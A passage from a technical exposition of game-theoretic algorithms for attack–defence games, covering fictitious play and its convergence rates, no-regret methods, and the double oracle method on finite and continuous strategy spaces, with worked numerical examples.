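The proof is by induction on the size of the table. With one option per side there is nothing to choose and the gap is zero. For a larger table, suppose we want a gap below ε. By the induction hypothesis, there is a number of rounds *T* after which the gap is below ε/2 in every smaller table. Robinson cuts the run into stretches of *T* rounds and looks at how much the difference between the highest attack total and the lowest defence total can grow:

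- If some option is never a best response during a stretch, the players behave as if it were not in the table. The difference then grows by less than ½ε*T*, as it would in the smaller table.
- If every option is a best response at some point during a stretch, no total can be far from the best one at the end. The difference is then at most 4*aT*, where *a* is the largest entry in the table, ignoring signs.

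Counting from the last stretch of the second kind, the difference after *t* rounds is less than 4*aT* + ½ε*t*. Dividing by *t* gives a gap below ε once *t* reaches 8*aT*/ε.

The theorem applies only to the frequencies, not to the individual choices. Berger notes that if the choices converge, they must be constant from some round on, and the limit is a pure equilibrium. Our table has no pure equilibrium, so both sides never stop switching. In the simultaneous run, the attacker plays A1 once, then A3 three times, A2 six times, A1 nine times and A3 twelve times. The order is the same as in the alternating loop, but the attacker stays with each choice for longer than the one before.

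The averages can still settle because the runs grow slowly compared with the whole history. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) shows that the run lengths in rock-paper-scissors are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The hundredth run lasts 199 rounds, about 2% of the 10,000 rounds played by then.

An operator who uses fictitious play to plan a defence must therefore deploy configurations in proportion to their frequencies rather than deploy only the final one. After round 6 in the table above, the defender's frequencies are the equal mix, but the last configuration, D2, would let A1 succeed 60% of the time if deployed alone.

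### How fast the average converges

Robinson's proof also implies a very weak bound on the number of rounds. Each time the induction adds an option, it multiplies the number of rounds by a factor proportional to 1/ε. It takes *m* + *n* − 2 additions to get from a one-by-one table to one with *m* rows and *n* columns, so the gap after *t* rounds is at most of order *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)). For our table that is *t*^(−1/4).

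In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play's true convergence rate is *t*^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, however large. This was plausible because several related methods achieve that rate, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play reaches 1/*t*. Nobody found a counterexample until 2014.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, studied a simple game in which both players pick one of *n* options and the first player scores 1 if they match. They constructed a run in which the gap falls only like *t*^(−1/*n*). With three options, the players first reach a point where both can ignore the third option for a while. They then play a slow run of the two-option game, return to a level position, and repeat the process for longer. The four-option run contains three-option runs in the same way.

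This construction needs ties at many steps, and each time Daskalakis and Pan choose the option that keeps convergence slow. Karlin's formulation allowed this, but real players are unlikely to break ties this way. In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that play in the same game converges at Karlin's rate if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. That left a weaker form of the conjecture, in which the tie-breaking rule is fixed or there are no ties.

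Wang disproved the weaker form with a ten-by-ten game that has no ties after the first round. Nine of the options form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting totals. Play stays within one copy for a long phase, then moves to the next and eventually returns to the first. The payoffs between copies undo the progress of earlier phases, so each copy behaves as if fictitious play had restarted. The *k*-th phase lasts about *k*² rounds and raises the highest total by about *k*. After *k* phases there have been about *k*³ rounds and the highest total is about *k*², so the gap is of order *k*²/*k*³ = 1/*k*, or *t*^(−1/3).

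Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number *k* of at least 2, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 options per side in which the gap falls like *t*^(−1/*k*), again without ties after the first round. They start from rock-paper-scissors and enlarge the game in steps. Each step keeps the previous game as a block, adds an option that ends a phase, and adds others that restore the relative totals so that another long phase can begin. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and verified the main proof in Lean, a program for checking proofs.

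If the gap were exactly *t*^(−1/*k*), a gap of 0.01 would take 100^*k* rounds. The table ignores constant factors, which depend on the game.

| Result | Options per side | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlin's conjecture | any | *t*^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Bound from Robinson's proof | 3 | *t*^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Bound from Robinson's proof | 10 | *t*^(−1/18) | 10³⁶ |
| Daskalakis and Pan, worst ties | 10 | *t*^(−1/10) | 10²⁰ |
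| Wang | 10 | *t*^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| Abernethy and colleagues, *k* = 4 | 20 | *t*^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Abernethy and colleagues, *k* = 8 | 76 | *t*^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |

The constant is small in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1. Wang's formulas give a gap of 4/(3√*t*) at the end of every third run, so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 18,000 rounds, compared with 10,000 if the constant were 1.

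In 2019, Roughgarden listed as open whether, with consistent tie-breaking, the number of rounds needed is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of options and 1/ε. The new family shows that it is not. Any such polynomial has a highest power of 1/ε, and a game with a larger *k* needs more rounds than the polynomial allows once ε is small enough. It remains open whether games without ties can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows. The exponent in the 2026 games shrinks like one over the square root of the number of options, whereas in Robinson's bound it shrinks like one over the number of options.

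These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations, on games with random payoffs and random tie-breaking, were consistent with Karlin's rate. An operator can stop when the gap is small enough without relying on any of these rates, because the totals that fictitious play already computes give the gap in every round.

### Choosing the step size

In ordinary fictitious play, the new choice has weight 1/(*t* + 1) in the average and the old average has the rest. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight in each round to minimise the gap. If both sides' best responses remain best after a step of weight η, the gap is multiplied by exactly 1 − η, so large steps are worth taking when they don't change the best responses.

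Taken literally, this greedy rule can get stuck. If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best weight on paper is 2/3. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses, and if the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, no step reduces the gap. In their test, the program escaped only because rounding errors made some steps slightly larger than zero. The *almost greedy* version therefore requires a small minimum step.

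Markakis and Santorinaios prove that the method's gap falls like 1/(*cT*), where *T* is the number of rounds and *c* is a constant that depends on the game. If *c* were 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 100 rounds, but *c* can be very small in some games, which may then need many more. In their experiments on random games with *n* options per side, the gap was roughly proportional to *n*/*T*. The method suits an analyst who computes both sides' strategies. It is less plausible as a description of real opponents, because they would have to agree on a step that minimises their joint gap.

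### Shapley's game

Robinson's theorem applies only to zero-sum games and games with the same best responses as a zero-sum game. It therefore still applies when each player has running costs that depend only on that player's own choice.

In 1964, Shapley showed that fictitious play can fail to converge in other games with only three options per side. In his example, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player gets 1 if both pick the same number. The second player gets 1 if the choices are (1, 3), (2, 1) or (3, 2), where the first player's number comes first. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

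Suppose both players start with 1. The first player is satisfied, but the second eventually switches to 3 to get a payoff of 1. The first player then switches to 3, and the second switches to 2. Play cycles through the pairs (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1).

The runs become longer, as in rock-paper-scissors, but here they grow exponentially. Each run is eventually about 1.466 times as long as the one before it, so the latest run makes up about 32% of the whole history. The frequencies therefore keep swinging and never approach the equal mix.

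Shapley's proof does not depend on the tie-breaking rule, and with small changes it covers alternating moves. It also works for a range of payoffs, so the failure to converge is not due to one particular choice of numbers. He suggested that this failure occurs only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. An attack–defence game could have both if, as in the earlier example, a service crash hurts both sides.

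Fictitious play does converge in some games that are not zero-sum. Berger proves that with alternating moves and no ties, it reaches a pure equilibrium in every game with an ordinal potential. Whenever the players switch from one pair of strategies to another, a sequence of improving moves leads from the old pair to the new one, and in a potential game such moves cannot form a cycle. The proof fails for simultaneous moves because two players trying to match each other may both switch at once and miss again.

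Roughgarden considers *uncoupled* learning rules, in which each player initially knows only his own payoffs and learns from the opponent's choices. No such rule can quickly reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in every two-player game. Naming a choice takes only a few bits, so a rule that always succeeded within a few rounds would let the players find an approximate equilibrium by exchanging very little information. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that in general two-player games the players must exchange a great deal of information in the worst case. The result does not rule out slow convergence, and it does not apply to zero-sum games, where a player who knows his own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

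### No-regret methods

In fictitious play, each side always plays its single best option, even if another is almost as good. The *exponential weights* method, a close relative of multiplicative weights, shifts probability gradually. Each option starts with weight 1 and is played with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the attacker multiplies each family's weight by *e*^(η*s*), where *s* is the family's success rate against the defender's current mix and η is a step size. The defender does the same with −η.

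For example, if an attacker starts with equal weights, faces D1 and uses η = 1, the probabilities of A1, A2 and A3 become 0.258, 0.316 and 0.426. Fictitious play would put all the probability on A3.

This method limits *regret*, which is the average payoff of the best single option in hindsight minus the player's own average payoff. Roughgarden shows that with *n* options and a suitable step size, expected regret after *T* rounds is at most of order √(log *n* / *T*), whatever the opponent does. Methods whose regret tends to zero in this way are called *no-regret* methods.

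In a zero-sum game, the gap between the average strategies equals the sum of the two sides' regrets. Let *s̄* be the average success rate over the whole run. The best attack on the defender's average mix scores *s̄* plus the attacker's regret, and the best defence against the attacker's average mix lowers the success rate to *s̄* minus the defender's regret. The gap is the difference between these two rates. If the sides have *m* and *n* options, it falls below ε after on the order of log(*m* + *n*)/ε² rounds. For 100 options per side and a gap of 0.01, that is about 53,000 rounds, ignoring the constant. The method avoids the extremely slow rates of fictitious play in every such game.

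The guarantee also makes exponential weights safer against a live attacker. If the defender uses fictitious play with a fixed tie-breaking rule, an attacker who knows the rule and the history can work out the next configuration. In our table, the defender would then face a success rate of 60% in every round. With exponential weights, the defender faces an expected average of at most 1/3 plus regret, because against any mix of attacks some configuration holds the rate to 1/3 or less. As with the equal mix, the defender only has to keep the draw secret.

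The latest mixes still don't converge, however. Write *p* and *q* for the two sides' current mixes and *p*\* and *q*\* for the equal mixes. We can measure the attacker's distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p*\*ᵢ log(*p*\*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), and the defender's in the same way. Because the exponential function is convex, one update changes these distances as follows:

- The attacker's distance changes by at least η(*S*(*p*, *q*) − *S*(*p*\*, *q*)).
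- The defender's distance changes by at least η(*S*(*p*, *q*\*) − *S*(*p*, *q*)).

Adding the two gives at least η(*S*(*p*, *q*\*) − *S*(*p*\*, *q*)). Both terms in the bracket equal 1/3 because each involves an equal mix, so the bracket is zero and the total distance never falls. It rises with every update unless the players are exactly at equilibrium. The two mixes cycle around the equal mix in the same order as the alternating loop and move further from it, while their averages approach it. As with fictitious play, the operator has to deploy the average.

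Exponential weights must update a weight for every option in each round, even though the number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of the number of options. With the 10¹⁶ checkpoint placements of the Mumbai problem, this is infeasible unless the weights have structure that a program can exploit. Fictitious play needs only one best response per side in each round, so it remains usable when the options cannot all be listed. Researchers on intrusion defence have combined it with learned responses for this reason.

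## Growing a finite menu with the double oracle method

Linear programming gives an exact equilibrium but needs the whole table. Fictitious play needs only best responses but can take an enormous number of rounds. The *double oracle* method combines the two by solving a small table exactly, then using best responses to find options that the table should have included. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in 2003 in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their example is a robot that must reach a goal in a mapped room while an adversary's hidden sensors watch for it. The robot's options are paths, which are far too numerous to list, and the adversary's are sensor placements.

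An *oracle* is a procedure that returns a best response to the opponent's strategy from the full set of options. The robot's oracle is a shortest-path algorithm that gives more weight to parts of the room the sensors are likely to see. The *full game* contains every option, and the *restricted game* contains only those on the two current menus.

### The procedure

In attack–defence terms, the method works as follows:

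1. Give each side a menu with one arbitrary option.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, with mix *p* for the attacker and mix *q* for the defender.
3. Use the attacker's oracle to find the best attack on *q* in the full game. Call its success rate *U*.
4. Use the defender's oracle to find the best configuration against *p* in the full game. Call the success rate under it *L*.
5. If both answers are already on the menus, stop. Otherwise add the new ones and return to step 2.

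Step 2 is the linear program from the proof of the minimax theorem, limited to the current menus. The defender chooses the *q*ⱼ and *w* to

minimise *w*, subject to Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ ≤ *w* for every family *i* on the attacker's menu, Σⱼ *q*ⱼ = 1 and *q*ⱼ ≥ 0,

where the sums cover only the defender's menu. The dual program gives the attacker's mix. Tang (2018), in *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion*, writes out both programs for a defender who places monitors in a network to catch a spreading virus. The size of these programs depends on the menus, however large the full sets are.

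Here is a complete run on the three-by-three table, starting from A1 and D1:

| Iteration | Attacker's menu | Defender's menu | Restricted value | Best attack, *U* | Best defence, *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | D1 | 0.1 | A3, 0.6 | D1, 0.1 |
| 2 | A1, A3 | D1 | 0.6 | A3, 0.6 | D3, 0.1 |
| 3 | A1, A3 | D1, D3 | 0.243 | A2, 0.514 | D1, 0.243 |
| 4 | A1, A2, A3 | D1, D3 | 0.413 | A2, 0.413 | D2, 0.175 |
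| 5 | A1, A2, A3 | D1, D2, D3 | 0.333 | A1, 0.333 | D1, 0.333 |

In iteration 3, for example, the defender plays D1 with probability 2/7 and D3 with probability 5/7. This holds A1 and A3 to 0.243, but A2 gets 0.514, so the method adds A2 to the menu. Iteration 5 produces the equal mix and adds no strategies, so the run stops.

### Why it stops, and why it stops at an equilibrium

Every iteration except the last adds at least one option to a menu, and the method never removes one. If the full sets contain *m* families and *n* configurations, at most *m* + *n* − 2 iterations can add an option, so the method solves at most *m* + *n* − 1 restricted games. The run above solved five restricted games, the maximum for a three-by-three table. The method saves work only when it stops long before the menus are complete.

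If the method stops because both best responses are already on the menus, the two mixes are an equilibrium of the full game. The defender's mix *q* is optimal in the restricted game, so no family on the attacker's menu scores more than the restricted value against it. The best attack against *q* in the full game is on that menu, so no other attack scores more either. By the same argument, no configuration in the full game holds the attacker's mix *p* below the restricted value. Neither side can therefore gain by changing alone.

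The oracles' answers also bound the value of the full game before the method converges. A defender who plays *q* never concedes more than *U*, so the value is at most *U*. An attacker who plays *p* always gets at least *L*, so the value is at least *L*. The difference *U* − *L* is the equilibrium gap in the full game, and McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping once it falls below a chosen tolerance.

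The restricted value can be above or below the full value, so it is not a bound on it. In the run above, it goes from 0.1 to 0.6, then to 0.243, 0.413 and 0.333. But the bounds from earlier iterations remain valid, so after iteration 4 the full value must lie between 0.243 and 0.413, even though the latest *L* is only 0.175. An operator who stops early should deploy the mix that gave the lowest *U* so far, which may not be the latest one.

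The termination argument doesn't require a zero-sum game, but these bounds do. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) also notes that when the game isn't zero-sum, even finding an equilibrium of the restricted game is hard in general.

### One iteration with a new attack

Now suppose the three-by-three table is only the restricted game and the attacker has other families. Against the defender's equal mix, the attacker's oracle returns a new family, A4, which succeeds with probability 0.9 against D1 and 0.2 against each of D2 and D3. Its success rate against that mix is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.433. Suppose also that the defender's oracle finds no configuration that holds the attacker's equal mix below 1/3. The value of the full game then lies between 0.333 and 0.433.

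Adding A4 gives a restricted game with four rows. In the new equilibrium, the defender plays D1, D2 and D3 with probabilities 17/75, 26/75 and 32/75. The attack families then succeed at these rates:

- A1: (0.1 × 17 + 0.6 × 26 + 0.3 × 32)/75 = 0.359
- A2: (0.3 × 17 + 0.1 × 26 + 0.6 × 32)/75 = 0.359
- A3: (0.6 × 17 + 0.3 × 26 + 0.1 × 32)/75 = 0.283
- A4: (0.9 × 17 + 0.2 × 26 + 0.2 × 32)/75 = 0.359

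The attacker plays A1, A2 and A4 with probabilities 35/75, 21/75 and 19/75, which gives 0.359 against every configuration, so the value of the restricted game is 0.359. The defender has cut the worst-case rate among the four known attacks from 0.433 to 0.359 by using D1 less often. If neither of the next two oracle calls finds an improvement, 0.359 is also the value of the full game.

### Why old options stay on the menu

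The attacker no longer uses A3 in this equilibrium, but deleting it could make the analysis cycle like the alternating loop. Suppose the defender's oracle now finds a configuration D5 that limits A1, A2 and A4 to a success rate of 0.2 but lets A3 succeed 90% of the time. Against the attacker's current mix, D5 concedes only 0.2, down from 0.359. If the analyst had deleted A3, the defender would switch to D5 entirely, and the attacker's oracle would then find A3 again.

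With A3 still on the menu, the defender plays D5 only about 10% of the time, and the value of the restricted game falls only slightly, to 0.343. The attacker goes back to using A3 about 20% of the time. Adding an option can therefore change how often the players use the old ones, but it does not remove them from the menu.

Responding to mixes also lets the method find options that the alternating loop misses. In the four-by-four table with A0 and D0, for example, the loop starting from A1 never reaches the saddle point. The double oracle method starting from A1 and D1 repeats the first four iterations in the table above. In the fifth, both sides use equal mixes of the three specialised options. A0 is the best attack on the defender's mix, at 0.4, and D0 is the best defence against the attacker's mix, at 0.3. The method adds both to the menus and stops at the saddle point in the sixth iteration,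 with a value of 0.35.

### When only one side's list grows

If one side has few enough options to list, only the other side's menu has to grow. McMahan and colleagues call this the single oracle algorithm. In the robot example, the linear program contains every sensor placement but only the paths found so far. Solving it gives the best mix of placements against those paths, and the shortest-path algorithm then finds the path that this mix covers least well. That path is added to the program, and the process repeats until the shortest-path algorithm returns a path the program already contains. This is an application of Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method for splitting up large linear programs.

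The one-sided version becomes impractical when the complete list is long. Two sensors can be placed among 100 locations in 4,950 ways, and the program must store a cost for every possible move under each placement. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, the double oracle version was faster on all seven test problems, mainly because it stored fewer placements.

Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira (2025), in *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks*, use a one-sided list with a defender who doesn't randomise. Their test case is a network of ten nodes. The attacker inserts false data into the messages that three of the nodes send, and the defender places sensors on up to three nodes. The payoff is the largest disruption the attacker can cause without setting off an alarm. The defender starts with random sensor positions, and each round, or "cognitive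 level", has two steps:

1. Find the three-node attack that does the most damage with the current sensors, and add it to the list.
2. Choose the sensors that minimise the sensor cost plus the worst disruption from any attack on the list.

If the defender considered only the latest attack, this method would be the alternating loop. Because the defender considers the whole accumulated list, a repeated attack means that the defender has finished. The current sensors are the best choice against the attacks on the list, and if the most damaging attack against those sensors in the full set is already listed, no unlisted attack can do more damage.

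There are 120 ways to choose three nodes out of ten, and the defender might have to list every one of these attacks, so the worst-case bound of Nguyen and colleagues is 120 levels. In their example, the process settled at level 17, where the most damaging attack had first appeared at level 2. The defender had listed 17 different attacks by then, and solving the problem against all 120 gave the same sensor positions.

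The worst-case disruption did not fall steadily. It was 322 at level 11, close to the final 316, but rose to 351 and 427 at the next two levels. At level 11, the best result against the listed attacks was only 198, including sensor costs, so the defender could not yet tell how good the current sensors were.

This version finds the best single configuration, which can be much worse than the best mix. In our three-by-three table, a defender who starts with A1 on the list chooses D1, adds A3, chooses D3 and adds A2. The process then stops with a worst case of 0.6. Keeping a list therefore ends the cycling but does not replace randomising.

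### How many iterations it takes

The method is often fast in practice. In tests by McMahan and colleagues, it took between 14 and 47 iterations on problems with 16 to 328 sensor placements. On a problem with 92 placements, it took 18 seconds, while a direct linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of iterations usually give strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate.

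One explanation is that many games have an equilibrium that uses few options. In the robot example, the optimal mix for a problem with 32 placements put 99% of its probability on four of them. The final menus must contain every option that the equilibrium uses, and each iteration adds at most one option per side, so an equilibrium that uses many options takes many iterations to find.

*GUARD* (Krever, Černý et al., 2025) compares realistic security games with randomised versions. It builds patrol games from elephant tracking data in Cameroon and from maps of infrastructure in Manhattan. In the elephant games, the double oracle method typically converged faster and more smoothly on the realistic versions, whose equilibria also used fewer options. In the randomised infrastructure games, the gap often oscillated strongly. These are only two types of game, but the results suggest that tests on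 randomised games may understate how well the method works on real problems.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that the method can still be extremely slow. In their first example, one player picks a string of *k* bits and the other tries to guess it. There are 2^*k* strings, and in the only equilibrium both players choose uniformly among all of them. Both menus must therefore contain every string before the method can stop with an exact solution. For *k* = 20, that is more than a million strings in each menu.

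An approximate solution takes far less time. Suppose both menus contain the same *t* strings. The guesser is right with probability 1/*t*, and the other player could reduce this to zero by picking a string outside the menu, so the gap in that probability is 1/*t*. Adding a new string to both menus takes two iterations, one for each menu. About 200 iterations are therefore enough for a gap of 0.01, however long the strings are.

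Their *bigger-number game* is more troubling because even an approximate solution takes exponentially long. Each player picks a number from 0 to 2^*k* − 1. The player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly 1, and a tie scores 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the top number. If both menus start with 0, the best response is 1, because winning by exactly 1 scores the most. In the next restricted game both players pick 1, so the best response is 2, and so on up to the top number.

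If the starting numbers are random, the larger is on average about two-thirds of the way up, and each iteration raises the largest listed number by at most 1. The expected number of iterations is therefore at least about 2^*k*/3, or 350,000 for *k* = 20. Keeping old options doesn't help here, since the alternating loop climbs to the top in the same way. Adding the top number to both starting menus would end the run immediately.

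The example also shows that a common stopping rule can end a run too early. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* notes that programs usually stop when the restricted value changes by less than some threshold between iterations. When both players start with 0, the restricted value of the bigger-number game is 0 in every iteration, so this rule would stop the run after the second iteration. Each player could still gain 2 points by switching, and the gap *U* − *L* would be 4. Using the gap as the stopping rule avoids this mistake and takes no extra oracle calls.

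"Exponentially long" means relative to the length of the game's description. A simple machine with a number of states proportional to *k* can compare two *k*-bit numbers digit by digit, yet each player has 2^*k* options. The number of iterations never exceeds the total number of options, but that total can be far too large for the bound to be useful. If the numbers had no upper limit, the iteration would never end.

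The number of iterations can also depend on how the oracle breaks ties. If any larger number wins exactly 1 point, every larger number is a best response to the current one. The method would finish almost at once if the oracle happened to return the top number, but would again take about 2^*k* iterations if the oracle always returned the next number up.

It is unclear how likely a real attack–defence game is to behave like the bigger-number game. The climb in that game is slow because the best reply is always the smallest step beyond what the opponent already has. Attackers who make minimal changes to get past each new filter may behave similarly, but the robot's paths apparently don't.

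### Variants with better guarantees

Some variants avoid the exponential number of iterations in games that take the form of a tree of successive decisions. Zhang and Sandholm name two, *sequence-form double oracle* (Bošanský and colleagues, 2014) and *extensive-form double oracle* (McAleer and colleagues, 2021). Both need at most polynomially many iterations in the size of the tree. They let players recombine parts of the plans found so far, instead of treating each complete plan as one indivisible option. If one plan chooses 0 at two separate decisions and another chooses 1 at both, the restricted game also allows 0 at the first and 1 at the second, so a few plans can cover a very large number of combinations. The guarantee is less useful when the tree is exponentially large, as it is if we write out every possible course of the bigger-number game.

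A simpler change is to add a best response only if it improves the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. This removes one of Zhang and Sandholm's slow examples, in which the method keeps adding responses that gain nothing. It doesn't help in the bigger-number game, where every new response gains 2 points. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether it guarantees polynomial time in tree-shaped zero-sum games.

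*Online double oracle* replaces the linear program with multiplicative weights on the current menus. After *T* rounds its gap is of order √(*k* log *k* / *T*), where *k* is now the size of the larger final menu. Each time a menu grows, the method makes that player's weights equal again, which discards what the player has learned. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives a new option the weight it would have had if it had been on the menu from the start. This takes only one calculation, because the option's total past score equals the number of past rounds times its score against the opponent's average mix.

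If the defender's average over 100 rounds is an equal mix of D1, D2 and D3, A4 would have scored 43.3 over those rounds and each of the old families 33.3. With a step size of 0.1, A4's weight is then *e*^(0.1 × 10) ≈ 2.7 times that of each old family, so the attacker starts playing A4 about 48% of the time, compared with 25% after a reset. Wang and colleagues prove that starting this way improves the rate to √(*k*/*T*) if the total penalty for adding options grows at most in proportion to *k*. Their experiments support this condition, but they don't prove it in general. The bound covers only the options found so far, so an undiscovered attack could still do much better.

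In some games, the menus are guaranteed to stay small. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, study games in which a player has a small, unknown set of *r* options that always score higher than all the others. Their motivating example is debate in natural language, where only a tiny fraction of possible strings of words make a meaningful argument. Every best response belongs to the small set, so the double oracle method never adds any other options to the menu. If both sides of a zero-sum game have such sets, with *r*₁ and *r*₂ options, the method takes at most *r*₁ + *r*₂ + 1 iterations, however many options exist in total.

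Without such structure, other algorithms that rely only on best-response oracles can face the same difficulty as double oracle. Buzaglo and colleagues cite a lower bound by Hazan and Koren showing that such algorithms cannot in general achieve low regret unless their running time grows with the total number of options.

### The cost of each oracle call

A small number of iterations is of little use if each one takes too long. McMahan and colleagues' program spent at least 90% of its running time on the robot's oracle, even though that oracle only has to find a shortest path, which is easy. In other finite games, finding a best response is much harder. Shakarian, Lei and Lindelauf (2014), in *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure*, consider an attacker who disables several power stations to start a chain of failures, and a defender who protects some of the stations in advance.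 If the attacker can hit only one station, the defender can find a best response easily by multiplying each station's probability of attack by the damage it would cause and protecting the stations with the highest results. With larger attacks, both sides' best-response problems are NP-hard in general.

In Tang's network-monitoring game, finding the defender's best response is also NP-hard. Each entry in the table is the probability that a given set of monitors detects a given outbreak in time. Even a single entry is hard to compute exactly, so Tang suggests estimating it by sampling.

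An approximate oracle weakens the guarantee. If the attacker's oracle always comes within δ of the best success rate, the game's value is at most *U* + δ, so the operator still has a bound. But a search with no known error limit can miss the best attack. Shakarian and colleagues use a greedy method that builds up an attack one station at a time. Attacking two stations together can do far more damage than attacking them separately, so the usual accuracy guarantees for greedy methods don't apply. If the search misses such a pair, *U* may be lower than the game's true value, and double oracle can stop at a defence that the missing attack would defeat. Oracles that learn their responses by trial and error have the same weakness.

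## Infinite strategy spaces and the restrictions that restore convergence

So far every full set of options has been finite, even when it was too large to list. But a detection threshold can take any value between 0 and 1, and an attacker can alter an image by any small amount. With infinitely many options, best-response iteration can fail because a player has no best response or because the game has no equilibrium. It can also miss an equilibrium that does exist, as it did in finite games.

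### A game without a top number

Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins 1 point from the other player. If the numbers are equal, nobody wins. Against a single number, every larger number is a best response. If the opponent chooses at random, there may be no best response. Suppose the opponent names 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. A player who names *N* wins with probability 1 − 1/2^*N* and loses with probability 1/2^(*N*+1), so the expected payoff is 1 − 1.5/2^*N*. This rises with *N* but never reaches 1, so no number is a best response.

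The game has no equilibrium either, even in mixed strategies. Whatever mix the opponent uses, a player can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing a large enough number. Both players would therefore need an expected payoff of 1 in equilibrium, which is impossible because their payoffs sum to zero.

If its oracles always return the next number up, the double oracle method climbs as it did in the bigger-number game, but it never stops because there is no largest number. Each player could always win a point by going one higher, so the equilibrium gap stays at 2. If an analyst capped the numbers at 100, both players would pick 100 in equilibrium. With a cap of 1,000 they would pick 1,000, so the equilibrium depends entirely on the cap.

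Adding a cost that grows with the number named removes the problem. If naming *n* costs 0.01*n*, a player who names more than 200 gets less than 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the worst result of naming 0. Nobody would name more than 200, so the game is effectively finite and has an equilibrium. Real attackers and defenders have limited budgets, so endless escalation in a model probably means it has left out a cost.

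### What compactness and continuity guarantee

A set of numbers or vectors is *compact* if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. The thresholds from 0 to 1 form a compact set, but the set is no longer compact if 1 is removed. A payoff is *continuous* if small enough changes in the players' choices change the payoff by as little as we like. In 1952 Irving Glicksberg proved that every zero-sum game with compact strategy sets and a continuous payoff has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Such a game also has a value, and each player has a pure best response to every mix.

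An equilibrium may have to mix over infinitely many options, which a finite menu can approximate but not contain. Suppose each side picks a number between 0 and 1, and moving either choice by some distance changes the payoff by at most that distance. If both menus list every hundredth, every option is within 0.005 of a listed one. At an equilibrium of the restricted game, neither side can then gain more than 0.005 by switching to an unlisted option, so the gap in the full game is at most 0.01. The grid becomes too large when each option has many settings. With ten settings instead of one, a grid with the same spacing has about 10²⁰ points.

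### Double oracle on continuous games

The double oracle method doesn't need a grid. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, let the oracles search the full infinite sets, while the menus stay finite. They prove two results for compact sets and continuous payoffs:

- If the method stops once the gap is at most ε, for some ε above zero, it stops after finitely many iterations at a mix of finitely many options.
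- If it demands a gap of exactly zero, it may run forever. The sequence of mixes then has at least one subsequence that converges, and the limit of every such subsequence is an equilibrium.

A counting argument shows why the first result holds. In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, if the gap is still above 0.01, at least one side's new option beats the restricted value by more than 0.005. That option must be more than 0.005 away from everything already on that side's menu, because a closer one could not gain so much. The interval has room for at most 200 points that far apart, so the method must stop within about 400 iterations. With more settings per option, this bound grows as quickly as the grid does, and Adam and colleagues leave the actual speed as an open problem.

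One of their test games shows the difference between an approximate and an exact solution. The attacker picks *x* and the defender picks *y*, both between −1 and 1, and the attacker's payoff is

5*xy* − 2*x*² − 2*xy*² − *y*.

In equilibrium the attacker plays *x* = 0.2, and the defender plays *y* = 1 with probability 0.78 and *y* = −1 with probability 0.22. The value of the game is −0.48. The alternating loop does not reach this equilibrium. If the defender starts at *y* = 1, the attacker responds with *x* = 0.75, the defender switches to *y* = −1, the attacker moves to *x* = −1, and the defender returns to *y* = 1.

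If the double oracle method starts from *x* = 0.75 and *y* = 1, its menus contain exactly these four options by the third iteration. The defender needs no others. Each new attack then lies halfway between the two that the attacker is currently mixing:

| Iteration | Attacks in the mix | Best attack, *U* | Best defence, *L* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 and 0.75 | −0.269 | −1.800 | 1.531 |
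| 4 | −0.125 and 0.75 | −0.455 | −0.838 | 0.383 |
| 5 | −0.125 and 0.313 | −0.457 | −0.553 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.094 and 0.313 | −0.480 | −0.504 | 0.024 |
| 7 | 0.094 and 0.203 | −0.475 | −0.481 | 0.006 |

The two attacks approach 0.2 from opposite sides. In each iteration the distance between them halves and the gap falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the method needs only a few more iterations to meet any positive tolerance. But repeated halving from −1 and 0.75 never lands on 0.2, so the method reaches the exact equilibrium only in the limit. Adam and colleagues report that fictitious play was much slower on this game.

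The gap is a better stopping test than the options, which may never converge. Adam and colleagues give an example in which one player has a copy of every option, shifted by 2 along the scale. The oracle can keep alternating between originals and copies while the gap shrinks as before.
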